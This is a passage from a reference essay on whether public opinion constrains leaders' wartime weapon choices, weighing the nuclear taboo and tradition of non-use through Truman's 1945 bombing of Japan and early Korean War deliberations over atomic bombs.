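# Does Public Opinion Constrain Leaders' Wartime Choice of Weapons?

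## What would it mean for public opinion to constrain a choice of weapon?

Governments at war do not always use every weapon they have. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although several nuclear-armed states have fought, and some have lost, wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. Similarly, armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War but mostly did not in the Second. Political scientists and historians have proposed several reasons for this restraint. One, perhaps the first to come to mind in a democracy, is that voters would not tolerate the use of such weapons.

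*Public constraint* here means that a leader forgoes a weapon he would otherwise have used because he expects voters to punish its use. If a president rejects a weapon because he agrees with his generals that it would achieve nothing on the terrain where they are fighting, voters have not constrained him, even if nine in ten of them also oppose the weapon and policy therefore matches opinion.

*Public enabling* is the opposite of constraint, in that expected approval from voters makes a leader more willing to use a weapon. It gets less attention, probably because scholars came to the subject to explain restraint. Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, describes something close to it when reviewing how the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq affected American opinion. Early surges of support, and of deference to the president, made it easier to introduce institutional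 changes that were hard to reverse. Her subject is executive power rather than any particular weapon, but a leader could draw on the same early support when choosing weapons.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how hard it is to tell constraint from coincidence, though the choice there was whether to join a war. *Looking for Democratic Constraint* (Baum and Potter 2015) reports that in the month before the invasion, 52 percent of the British public opposed an attack and 29 percent supported one. Tony Blair, the prime minister, sent 45,000 troops anyway. Canada and France stayed out, and both governments cited opposition at home as a primary reason. Whether their voters constrained them depends on what the two governments would have done if the public had been indifferent. The reason they gave cannot settle this, because citing voters is also a polite way to refuse an ally.

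### Three explanations and the traces they should leave

Historians cannot observe what leaders would have chosen with a different electorate, so they rely on minutes, memoranda, diaries and interviews in which officials argued about a weapon before or after the decision. Those officials would have argued about different things depending on how much they were moved by fear of voters, their own norms or strategic calculation.

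If fear of voters held a leader back from using a weapon, his papers should show it. Officials would discuss polls, the date of the next election, the mood in Congress and likely press coverage. They would ask whether they could hide the weapon's use or persuade the public to accept it, and their objections would fade if they could. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, restate the old, general form of this logic to explain why democracies do not fight one another. In this account, leaders are beholden to voters, who dislike war because of the deaths and expense. They also note that the same logic ought to make democracies peaceful towards all countries, even though democracies do not behave that way.

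Public dislike of a war may also fail to restrain the choice of weapon, because voters who resent the war's burden on themselves might welcome a weapon that ended it sooner. The political scientist Alexander Downes concluded in a 2008 study of attacks on civilians that democratic leaders "pay little if any price" at home when they kill civilians in great numbers during a long or expensive war. He argued that voters are much more likely to abandon a war they think unwinnable. T. V. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition*, calls the study convincing. If Downes is right, expected public anger does little to restrain a desperate leader when he is most tempted to use such a weapon, and expected public relief may encourage him to use it.

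The best-known case for norms is Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). She defines a norm as a shared standard of right and wrong behaviour, and a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition associated with a sense of danger. The *nuclear taboo* is the shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. For Tannenwald, the taboo is the belief and not the behaviour, so a long period of non-use does not by itself prove that a taboo exists. She therefore looks for evidence in how officials talked, and expects this "taboo talk" to take two forms. An official may treat other people's belief in the taboo as a disadvantage of using nuclear weapons, and weigh it with other considerations. Or he may hold the belief himself and call using them simply wrong, or something his country does not do, without weighing the consequences.

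Both forms appear among American officials. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, reportedly said in October 1953 that the government must somehow "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons" (quoted in Paul 2009, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*). He plainly did not share the belief but had to reckon with it. Harry Truman, by contrast, told his cabinet in August 1945 that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He had ordered a halt to further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, according to Tannenwald (2005) in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*. She dates the first signs of a taboo to the 1950s, so Truman's revulsion in 1945 was his own and did not reflect an established norm.

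Tannenwald distinguishes the nuclear taboo's regulative effect, the injunction against first use, from its constitutive effects, which change how people categorise the world. Officials come to class nuclear weapons as "weapons of mass destruction", separate from "conventional" ones, and to think that a civilised state would not use them. As a by-product, which she calls a permissive effect, people, including voters, pay less attention to weapons outside the forbidden class. A taboo on atomic bombs may therefore shield very heavy bombing of other kinds from scrutiny, so the same public feeling could constrain a leader's use of one weapon and enable his use of another.

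Realists prefer to explain restraint by strategic calculation. Their school of international relations, which includes Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, explains what states do by power and interest and holds that norms add little. In their view, leaders hold back because the enemy may retaliate, the war may spread, the stockpile is small, there is nothing worth hitting, or allies would leave. If they are right, the papers should contain cost-benefit reasoning about those matters and no claims about right and wrong.

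The most common strategic explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is deterrence, but Tannenwald's 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, points out that countries have held back even when they faced no nuclear retaliation from their opponents. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, nor did Britain against Argentina in 1982 or the Soviet Union against the Afghan resistance. Deterrence therefore can't be the complete explanation, but other strategic reasons could still account for non-use, because a leader who fears no retaliation may still lack targets or worry about precedent. Paul argues against this broader explanation too. Strategic and tactical circumstances varied from war to war while non-use stayed constant, he argues, so something steadier was probably at work. This argument has some force, but less than it first appears,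 because non-use would also be constant if leaders had a different sufficient reason in each war, and there are few occasions on which anyone seriously considered using nuclear weapons.

### Taboo or tradition

Paul and Tannenwald agree that nuclear restraint since 1945 is partly normative, but they disagree about how strong the norm is and what sustains it. Paul calls it a *tradition*, an informal and partly restraining norm that governments maintain through precedent and concern for their reputation. He argues that it began when governments grasped how horrible the weapons' physical effects were, above all after the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s. In his account, leaders deterred themselves because they understood that using the weapons would make them look reckless, signal bad intentions and set a bad precedent. Each decision to abstain then became a reason for the next. Paul treats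 reputation as the primary cause and moral prohibition as a later reinforcement. Tannenwald holds that the full pattern of non-use cannot be explained without the nuclear taboo, though she does not claim that the taboo explains most of it.

Paul objects to the stronger word, "taboo", because a real taboo forbids even discussion of breaking it. People do not make contingency plans for incest or cannibalism, his two leading examples of modern taboos, but nuclear states have military strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances, and they have considered it in crises. International law also contained no explicit ban on use when Paul wrote. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, now bans use, but only for the states that have joined it. Tannenwald concedes that governments may own the weapons and openly prepare to fire them, which is odd for a taboo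 object. But she replies that a taboo is partly what people believe it to be, and that political and military leaders themselves began to use the word in the early 1950s, when the tradition of non-use was only a few years old.

Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, treat "taboo" and "tradition" as compatible and use "taboo" as shorthand for a strong normative aversion. That is reasonable for describing attitudes, but the difference still matters for predicting behaviour. Paul expects the tradition to give way under enough material and political pressure, and he read the nuclear doctrines of the 2000s, which widened the conditions for use, as a bad sign. An official who holds a taboo in Tannenwald's deeper sense would not weigh those pressures.

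The two scholars also give the public different roles. Paul emphasises international opinion, and the scientists, strategists, peace movements and leaders of developing countries whose arguments made nuclear use more damaging to a state's reputation. Because these are not a president's voters, a warning about "world opinion" in a memorandum is evidence that use risked damage to reputation abroad, but not, by itself, evidence of public constraint as defined above. Organised protest is one reason a leader in 1965 faced opinions that a leader in 1945 did not, though how far it built the norm is a separate question.

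### Why the explanations are hard to pull apart

Public opinion can be classified as either a material or a moral constraint. Tannenwald lists "certain kinds of public opinion constraints" among the material factors that rival her account, along with shortages of bombs and aircraft, but adds that public opinion can equally be how moral values enter policy. A commentary in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* groups domestic politics with the national interest and contrasts both with morality. The number of cases that support each explanation therefore depends on how the researcher classifies public opinion.

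Norms and public constraint are hard to separate because a norm can work through public opinion. A president with no moral objection to a weapon may hold back because he fears voters who think it an abomination. The norm is the ultimate cause, since without it the voters would not be angry, but it affects him through his fear of them. In the Franck report of June 1945, a group of atomic scientists urged alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan and hoped that the same process might make the bomb, like poison gas, unusable because "public opinion would disapprove". Norms compete with public constraint as an explanation only when the leader holds the norm himself and would have obeyed it even if no one were watching.

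Leaders' accounts of their motives may also be misleading. A president who has decided on military grounds may tell an eager general or an ally that the public would never accept the weapon, because that ends the conversation. One who feared the polls may remember the decision in his memoirs as a matter of conscience. Papers written before the decision, among people who had no need to impress one another, deserve more weight than either. Tannenwald admits that leaders have incentives to misstate their motives. Her best reply is that officials who wanted to use nuclear weapons, such as Dulles, complained about the taboo, and they had no reason to invent an obstacle to their own wishes. Their complaints are good evidence that a constraint existed, but weaker evidence about whose disapproval they had in mind, which might have been that of voters, allies or colleagues.

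Some statements can't be assigned to a single explanation. George Ball, a senior State Department official under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that revulsion had placed nuclear weapons under "a rigid taboo" and that the first nation to break it would face universal condemnation. The clause about revulsion supports Tannenwald, the one about condemnation supports Paul, and a realist could read the whole statement as advice on keeping allies.

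Silence in the records is even harder to interpret. Tannenwald allows that a taboo may become so widely assumed that nobody voices it. If so, a file with no discussion of nuclear weapons could reflect either a very strong taboo or officials' belief that the weapons were useless for the war in hand. Her partial remedy is to examine what she calls the burden of proof: whether the official who proposed the weapon or the one who opposed it had to justify himself in the meeting, and whether that changed from decade to decade. But this works only if somebody raised the subject in a meeting.

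Comparing cases can help show why a leader held back when single documents do not. If he feared voters, he should be less restrained when he can act in secret or after an election. If he was following his own norms, neither should matter. If his reasons were strategic, his restraint should depend on the size of the stockpile and the enemy's ability to retaliate, regardless of the polls. Korea and Vietnam allow some comparisons of this kind.

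### How voters' views could reach a decision

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo separate two mechanisms in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020). *Selection* means that voters choose leaders who already hold certain views on force. *Responsiveness* means that leaders in office adjust what they do to what voters want. Selection can work without any polling during a crisis. For example, the Spanish government that had joined the coalition in Iraq lost the election of March 2004, and its successor brought the troops home. To test responsiveness, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo gave members of the Israeli parliament a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. The results are discussed with the other experiments on officials.

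A leader can respond to public opinion without a poll. When he chooses a weapon in secret, he cannot ask the public about it, so he guesses how people will respond once they know. This guess, called the *anticipated reaction*, may decide his choice even if it is badly wrong. A historian who finds no polling on a weapon therefore has not ruled out public constraint.

Public opinion can also reach a leader indirectly, through legislators and allies. Legislators answer to their own voters, and they can hold hearings, withhold money or forbid a purchase. An allied government whose voters are appalled may threaten to close its bases or leave the coalition, as the British feared they might have to consider over Korea in 1950. Such a threat is a strategic problem for Washington, even though it began as public opinion abroad.

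Voters can constrain a leader's choice of weapon only if they find out about it. Baum and Potter argue that most citizens know little about events abroad and that leaders have every reason to keep it that way. For the public to constrain leaders, a country needs both an opposition strong and independent enough to raise the alarm and media that report its objections to a wide audience. Press freedom alone is not enough, because nearly all democracies have it, yet voters restrain leaders far more in some than in others. The prevailing view among communication scholars is that American journalists limit their coverage to the range of views that politicians debate, so the public hears little against a war when both parties support it. Baum and Potter mainly measure opposition by the number of parties in a country, so they would expect leaders in the United States, which has two, to be among the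 less constrained democratic leaders.

### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, the president has sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Truman established this arrangement in 1946, when he refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs and put them under a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The military later gained custody, but the authority stayed with the president, who may consult advisers and Congress before ordering a nuclear strike but needs the consent of neither. Presidents have also delegated this authority conditionally, as Truman's government did in Korea in April 1951.

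Because the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, there are few places to look for public constraint on that decision. A majority in Congress opposed to nuclear use cannot block an order and can only make the president expect trouble afterwards. Voters can influence the decision only through the president's expectations or through the election that put the president in office, and advisers matter chiefly for how they shape those expectations. More people share decisions about other weapons. Congress may refuse to fund a munition, a treaty may forbid it, and the services and field commanders decide much of what they fire without asking the White House. Public opinion could therefore affect these decisions at more points, but researchers are less likely to find evidence of its effect in one person's papers.

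### An illustrative calculation

The following sum is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a leader uses a weapon if

G − S − N − (v × e × P) > 0

G is the military gain he expects. S is the strategic damage, including retaliation, escalation and lost allies, and N is how much he minds breaking his own norms. The terms in the bracket concern voters. The chance that the decision becomes known is v, the chance that voters still care about it at an election is e, and the strength of their disapproval is P, which is negative if they approve.

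Let G = 10, S = 4, N = 3, P = 8 and e = 0.5. If the decision is certain to become known (v = 1), the voters' term is 4 and the total is −1, so the leader does not use the weapon. If the chance that it becomes known is one in five (v = 0.2), the voters' term falls to 0.8 and the total is +2.2, so he uses it. The voters hold the same opinions in both cases, but with these values they restrain him only if v is above 0.75.

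Public opinion constrains a leader only if he would otherwise have used the weapon and the voters' opposition is enough to stop him. This means G − S − N must be above zero, and the voters' term must be large enough to cancel it. If G is lowered to 6, G − S − N is −1, and the leader holds back even without considering the public. Adding the voters' term with v = 1 brings the total to −5, but the voters have made no difference. Someone who saw only the hostile polls and the unused weapon could not tell this case from the first.

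If G stays at 6 and voters approve, with P = −8, the total rises from −1 to +3, and the leader uses a weapon he would otherwise have left alone. Such approval is plausible. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll that Paul cites, taken before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, six in ten Americans said they would accept a nuclear response if Saddam Hussein ordered chemical or biological attacks on American troops.

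Selection changes a different term in the sum, N. If voters had earlier elected someone for whom N was 7 instead of 3, then with the original G of 10 the total would be −1 even when v is zero. That leader would hold back even if using the weapon could be kept completely secret. The voters would have influenced the choice, but no document from the crisis would show it.

The sum treats its terms as independent, but years of public revulsion can raise a leader's own N, and angry publics in allied countries raise S. The values of v and e are not fixed either. Leaders classify, deny and time their decisions, and a president in his second term cannot run again, though his party will. The value of v also differs a great deal between weapons. It is close to 1 for nuclear weapons because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion. When software picks the targets for an ordinary bomb, the crater does not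 reveal it, so whether the public ever learns of it depends on leaks, reporters, and opposition politicians who ask about it.

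## Did the American public influence the bombing of Japan?

Until 6 August 1945 American voters had no opinion of the atomic bomb, because almost none of them knew that it existed. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, employed some 150,000 people, but according to DeSantis's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment* (1985), the government hid its purpose from the public, most of the cabinet and nearly all of Congress. The government also hid its purpose from Harry Truman. As a senator he ran a committee that investigated war spending, but when he asked about the project, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused to let him look into it (Slavin, *When the president said yes to the bomb*). Truman had his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

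Because the atomic bomb was secret, pollsters could not ask about it and congressional committees could not hold hearings on it. Voters could therefore affect Truman's choice only through how he and his advisers expected them to react. The two did not have to match, but Truman and his advisers did guess at the country's response in 1945, and their clearest guesses were about the terms on which Japan might surrender, not the bomb.

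### Money, casualties and the invasion

The project cost about $2 billion, and a president who ended the war without using the bomb would have had to explain the bill to Congress. Roosevelt shared some of this worry. On 15 March 1945, four weeks before he died, he told Stimson about criticism that the scientists had sold him a "lemon". Stimson reassured him by pointing to the Nobel laureates working on the project. But the complaint was that the bomb would not work, and the successful test in New Mexico on 16 July settled that three weeks before Hiroshima.

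After the test, critics could have made the more damaging charge that the president had a weapon that might end the war and had not used it. The physicist Isidor Rabi, whom DeSantis quotes, raised this when explaining why a demonstration on a deserted island would have been a bad idea. He asked how Truman could explain to the American people that he had been too timid to try the bomb. Stimson argued in *Harper's* magazine in 1947 that nobody in his position could have held the bomb back and "afterwards look his countrymen in the face".

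Both men describe anticipated reaction very well, but they did so after the war, when the decision was being criticized. Earlier evidence suggests that Truman was less worried about the money. Wellerstein reports in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, noted with relief after the April briefing that Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent". The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most, so it is weak evidence of what Truman felt by July. Still, the fear of an angry Congress fits Roosevelt better than Truman.

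Truman's wish to avoid an invasion is much better documented. On 18 June he and the chiefs of staff reviewed a plan to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November, and he heard a range of casualty estimates. Kuznick (2007), in *The Decision to Risk the Future*, traces how the figures grew after the war, from 46,000 dead in a War Department prediction of 1945 to half a million in Truman's memoirs ten years later. This inflation weakens the later defence of the bombing more than it weakens the claim that Truman wanted to avoid an invasion, since 46,000 deaths would have been reason enough for most presidents to look for an alternative.

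It is hard to say whether Truman was thinking of the soldiers or of their families as voters, and he had no need to separate the two. But the polls do not show that the public was about to rebel over casualties. In a poll of 1 June 1945, nine times as many Americans wanted to fight on until they had beaten Japan on its own soil as wanted to accept a Japanese peace offer, according to the historian Paul Ham in *Hiroshima Nagasaki*, excerpted in The New Rambler. Voters were not pressing Truman to call off the landings. At most, they might have turned on him later if they learned that he had sent men ashore with an unused bomb in reserve.

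### Unconditional surrender

Fear of voters is easiest to document in the argument over surrender terms. The Allies demanded that Japan surrender unconditionally, and several American officials believed the Japanese would fight on unless the Allies promised they could keep their emperor. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, told Truman on 13 June that failing to clarify the point would prolong the war and cost many lives. But Ham cites polls in which large majorities favoured unconditional surrender and a third of Americans wanted Emperor Hirohito hanged.

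Officials discussed public opposition to softening the demand for unconditional surrender before the bombing, so their remarks are better evidence than any memoir. On 18 June Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, warned him that insisting on unconditional surrender would make the Japanese desperate and increase American casualties. Truman answered that he did not feel he could take any action to change public opinion on the matter, according to Alexander, in *The Emperor Preserves His Realm*. On 29 June John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, who was helping to draft a declaration to Japan, wrote that a promise about the emperor "may cause repercussions at home", though he saw little chance that Japan would accept without it. His memorandum is in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, an annotated collection of declassified papers.

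Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, objected to the promise in mid-July. He wrote that if it failed, it would encourage the Japanese and bring "terrible political repercussions" in the United States. His message appears in *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)*, a transcription of State Department records. Ham recounts that James Byrnes, who became secretary of state on 3 July, confided that Truman would be "crucified" if he accepted softer terms.

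Byrnes prevailed, and the sentence about the emperor was removed from the draft. Stimson (1945) wrote in his diary on 24 July that he had told Truman the assurance might decide whether Japan accepted. By then the text had gone to Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, and it was too late to change it. Truman said he would keep in mind the option of reassuring the Japanese verbally through diplomats if they held out on that one point. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded unconditional surrender and gave the alternative as "prompt and utter destruction".

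Voters therefore probably had some effect on what Truman offered Japan, and a softer offer was one of the main alternatives to the bomb. This effect is neither public constraint nor public enabling as defined earlier, because the punishment expected from voters was for softening the offer, not for using the bomb. Voters' influence could still have made the bombing more likely.

Two kinds of evidence count against that. Officials had military reasons for the same wording. General George Lincoln, an army planner, argued that terms which seemed to invite negotiation might prolong the war or lead to a compromise peace. The promise might also have failed. In messages that American codebreakers circulated on 22 July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow urged his government to accept unconditional surrender, provided only that the imperial house survived, and the foreign minister rejected the advice. On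 9 August, after Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, members of Japan's war council still held out for at least four conditions, including that no foreign army occupy the country.

Historians disagree about whether an earlier assurance about the emperor would have brought surrender. Herbert Bix, a biographer of Hirohito, thinks it probably would not have. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who used Japanese, Soviet and American sources, argues that a clear promise in the American reply of 10 August could have ended the war two or three days sooner, but both bombs had fallen by then. If Bix is right, public opinion made the Potsdam Declaration harsher without making the bombing any more likely.

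### Firebombing and the phrase "terror bombing"

By the summer of 1945, American bombers had been burning Japanese cities for months. On the night of 9–10 March, they killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo. The closest thing to a public debate about such attacks had come a few weeks earlier and concerned the bombing of Germany. In February, just after the bombing of Dresden, an Associated Press correspondent reported that Allied air commanders had decided on deliberate terror bombing of German cities. Allied headquarters denied it, and Stimson told reporters that the United States had no such policy.

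Officials evidently thought the phrase could do harm at home. They responded to the wording but did not change the bombing, and the great raid on Tokyo followed within about three weeks of the report. Officials who expect voters to object to a practice may stop it or may simply deny it, and in early 1945 denying it was enough.

American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026) describes Stimson as repeatedly lamenting Americans' indifference to the firebombing of Europe and Japan. His view is useful evidence because he had every reason to notice public pressure against killing civilians. The Interim Committee, the panel that advised Truman on the bomb, could therefore expect little outcry over bombing a city. On 31 May, with Stimson in the chair, it agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses".

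### Kyoto, and what Truman thought the target was

What restraint there was came from inside the government. On 29 May General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, spoke of the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of the bomb. According to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015), Marshall is the only high-level official whose doubts about using it on cities are on record from before Hiroshima. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, wanted to warn Japan first so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation".

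On 6 June, Stimson told Truman that he disliked the bombing of whole urban areas because it would give the country a reputation for atrocity. He also warned that it might leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb. The historian Barton Bernstein sees Marshall and Stimson as caught between an older morality, which forbade the deliberate killing of civilians, and a newer acceptance of total war. This fairly describes the 6 June conversation, though Stimson's practical worry about targets is hard to reconcile with his moral one.

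Groves wanted Kyoto, the former imperial capital, to be the first city bombed, but Stimson took it off the target list. When Stimson last raised the matter with Truman, on 24 July, he recorded that destroying Kyoto would cause such bitterness that the Japanese might side with the Russians after the war. He was worried about Japanese opinion, not American opinion. His intervention protected Kyoto but did not prevent the use of the bomb, as the order to the air force named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as targets.

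Truman seems to have understood the conversation differently. In his private journal the next day he wrote that "military objectives and soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". Bernstein and Richard Frank, another historian of the surrender, have suggested that Truman either failed to grasp the weapon's power or deceived himself about the target. Wellerstein, who recently returned to the archives, takes the entry literally. In his reading, Truman left the discussion of Kyoto mistakenly believing that he and Stimson had rejected a civilian target in favour of a military one.

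Some evidence suggests that Truman believed the bomb would hit a military target. Leahy complained to an interviewer in 1949 that Truman had told him it would be used only on military objectives, and that the planners had then killed as many women and children as they could. Truman also had little reason to lie about this in his private journal. But he later claimed to have gone over the list of cities in detail with Stimson and Marshall, although he said this when he was presenting himself as the man who had decided everything.

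The disagreement matters for judging whether voters influenced Truman. Messer notes that on 6 August Truman announced that the bomb had fallen on Hiroshima, "a military base". If Wellerstein is right, Truman believed this and had never had to consider how Americans would feel about the deliberate destruction of a city full of civilians. If he knew better, the announcement resembles Stimson's denial in February and would suggest that he expected at least some voters to object. The journal makes it more likely that he believed what he announced.

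### The halt after Nagasaki

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready sooner than planned, within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Until then the air force had been free to drop each bomb as it became available. That afternoon Truman told the cabinet about the halt. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, noted in his diary that Truman was horrified at the thought of another 100,000 deaths and disliked killing "all those kids". This reaction is consistent with Truman having believed that the targets were military and then learning otherwise.

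Truman was not giving voters what they wanted. In a Gallup poll published on 26 August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. In a Roper poll that autumn, 54 percent approved of the two bombs as dropped, and another 23 percent wished the United States had quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender. A further 14 percent would have bombed an unpopulated area first, and only 4 percent opposed any use. American Heritage counts only 1.7 percent of 595 newspaper editorials in 1945 as opposed. Public support did not extend to every weapon, however, as half of the Gallup respondents rejected poison gas even if it would have reduced American casualties.

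These polls were all taken after the surrender, so people were judging a weapon that seemed to have just won the war. Truman could not have seen them when he made his choice. They indicate only the reaction he would have faced, and in August 1945 far more people would have criticized him for stopping too soon than for continuing. Some did protest, including the general secretary of the Federal Council of Churches, who sent Truman a telegram opposing any further use of the bomb. Truman's reply gave no guarantees and compared the Japanese to a beast. His tone was harsher than it had been in cabinet, perhaps because he knew most of the country would prefer it.

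Truman lost little at first by acting on his scruples, though, because Japan's first offer to surrender had arrived that same morning, as he recorded in a diary entry held by the Truman Library. Japan had still not given its final answer on 14 August, when Truman was weighing a third atomic bombing, according to a British report reproduced in *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599* (National Security Archive, 2017). The surrender notice reached him hours later. National Geographic (2020) concludes that his threat to drop more bombs was no bluff. Strategy and revulsion both gave Truman reason to pause on 10 August, but revulsion alone seems unlikely to have restrained him for long.

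### How historians read the decision

Historians who stress military routine doubt that Truman decided much. An article in Not Even Past finds little documentary evidence that he ever made an affirmative decision, and concludes that we can be certain only that he did not stop a process already under way. Groves drafted the order, Stimson and Marshall approved it, and General Thomas Handy signed it on 25 July. Under it, the air force was to deliver additional bombs as soon as they were ready, so Nagasaki needed no new order. Wellerstein doubts that Truman understood that two bombs would fall in quick succession. According to Prologue Magazine, Truman's handwritten note "release when ready", sometimes cited as his approval of the bombing, cleared only the press statement announcing the bomb.

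On this reading, the public hardly mattered. Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb should be used, and Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls the decision one "not to override previous plans". Officials did think about the public before Hiroshima, and had drafted a press statement by the end of July, but they were planning how to tell people about the bomb rather than asking whether people would approve.

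Gar Alperovitz, the best-known of the historians who stress diplomacy, argues that Truman had other ways to end the war and used the bomb mainly to influence the Soviet Union. In May, Stimson called the bomb the "master card" in American diplomacy, and Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until July, when the scientists would have tested the weapon. Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that Truman timed the conference around the test, and Bernstein argues that Truman used the bomb mainly to end the war quickly and that influence over Moscow was a "bonus". If Alperovitz is right, Soviet leaders mattered more to the decision than American voters did. Hasegawa argues that Truman wanted revenge as well as a check on Soviet gains in Asia, and that he needed Japan to refuse the Potsdam terms in order to justify the bomb. This account leaves more room for public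 opinion, since a president who needs a justification has an audience in mind. Kuznick adds that Truman at first emphasised revenge for Pearl Harbor, and only later the lives saved.

Ham gives domestic politics the largest role. He argues that Truman had a political motive to insist on the harshest peace because most Americans wanted one. Richard Haynes, who wrote a study of Truman as commander-in-chief, makes a more cautious claim, which DeSantis adopts, that a president who stopped the bomb project would have had to justify himself to the bomb's makers, the generals "and eventually the people". Haynes lists the public last, and his main explanation is the project's momentum.

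The routine reading best fits the papers on the weapon, and it implies that public opinion permitted the bombing but did not push Truman into it. The order would almost certainly have gone out even if the public had been indifferent to Japan's fate. There is also no good evidence that Truman was reluctant and that the prospect of public approval decided the matter for him, as public enabling would require. He and his advisers may have taken approval so much for granted that nobody mentioned it. Still, the public's permission had a real effect, because officials who had watched the country accept the burning of Tokyo did not have to weigh an expected outcry against the military case for bombing another city.

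Public opinion had the most influence on the surrender terms, over which Truman, McCloy, Hull and Byrnes all spoke of political trouble at home. That influence helped cause the bombing only if Japan's leaders would have surrendered in July in exchange for a promise about the emperor, and the foreign minister's reply to his ambassador suggests that they would not have.

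## What kept atomic bombs out of the Korean War?

On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded the South, and the United States led a United Nations force to stop it. By August the northern army had pushed that force into a corner of the peninsula. General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, counter-attacked in September and advanced almost to the Chinese border, but in late November a large Chinese army drove him back. The front settled near the middle of Korea in 1951, and truce talks lasted until the armistice of 27 July 1953. The Americans had come near defeat twice and then spent two years in a stalemate that voters disliked. They had several hundred atomic bombs, and neither of the armies they were fighting had any. Unlike in 1945, the bomb was not a secret, so pollsters could ask about it, and a president could know what the public thought before deciding whether to use it.

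### The summer of 1950

Officials discussed the atomic bomb on the first evening of the war. According to minutes the State Department later published, Truman asked whether the air force could destroy Soviet air bases in the Far East. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, answered that it could if it used atomic bombs, and Truman told him to prepare plans. In July MacArthur suggested using atomic bombs on the tunnels and bridges that linked Korea with Manchuria and the Soviet Union. Truman did not act on this suggestion, but he let the air force send ten B-29 bombers to Guam with atomic bombs that were complete except for their nuclear cores. In *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War*, the historian Roger Dingman interprets such movements as diplomacy aimed at Beijing and Moscow.

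In late August, with the northern army still attacking, Gallup asked Americans whether the United States should use the atomic bomb in the war. Sixty percent said no and 28 percent said yes. George Gallup explained that some observers had expected the bad news to increase pressure for using the bomb. He was therefore testing whether the public would urge the president to use it.

Policy in August matched majority opinion, but there is no sign that public opinion produced it. MacArthur's idea had already come to nothing a month before the poll. His landing at Inchon on 15 September then turned the war against North Korea, and for two months nobody had much reason to raise the question of using atomic bombs.

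### Truman's press conference and Attlee's visit

The Chinese attack of late November raised the question again, and may have offered a target for one night, 25–26 November. *The 66th CCF Army at Taechon, Korea, as an Atomic Target* (Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues, 2012), an operations research study made during the war, found that a single air burst that night could have destroyed a Chinese army as a functioning force, if it was camped where American intelligence placed it, around a village in the north-west. But the researchers gave that intelligence only a low rating.

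On 30 November Truman told reporters that he would take whatever steps the military situation required. Asked whether that included the atomic bomb, he said that it included "every weapon that we have". According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1950), he added that there had always been active consideration of its use, that he did not want to see it used, and that it should not be used on innocent people who had nothing to do with the aggression. He also said that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons, which sounded as if MacArthur could decide. The White House issued a correction the same day, explaining that by law only the president could authorise the bomb and that he had not done so.

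Truman had said much the same in private, where he had less reason to sound humane than he did in front of reporters. When he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bomb, he told David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that it "isn't a military weapon" and that it wiped out women and children. Tannenwald quotes this remark and concludes that Truman recoiled from the thought of using the bomb in Korea. On 19 January 1953, his last full day in office, he wrote to another commissioner that the bomb was far worse than gas because it murdered civilians wholesale. But his revulsion was evidently not constant. In his private journal for January 1952, he imagined giving Moscow a ten-day ultimatum, with the destruction of Soviet and Chinese cities to follow. He seems never to have acted on the idea, and the entry reads as if he was tired and letting off steam.

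American commentators could discuss the bomb in practical terms. In an editorial on 1 December, The Charlotte News of North Carolina saw no moral distinction between the atomic bomb and other forms of mass destruction, but thought it was too early to use it because Korea had too few targets. One editorial can't represent the press as a whole.

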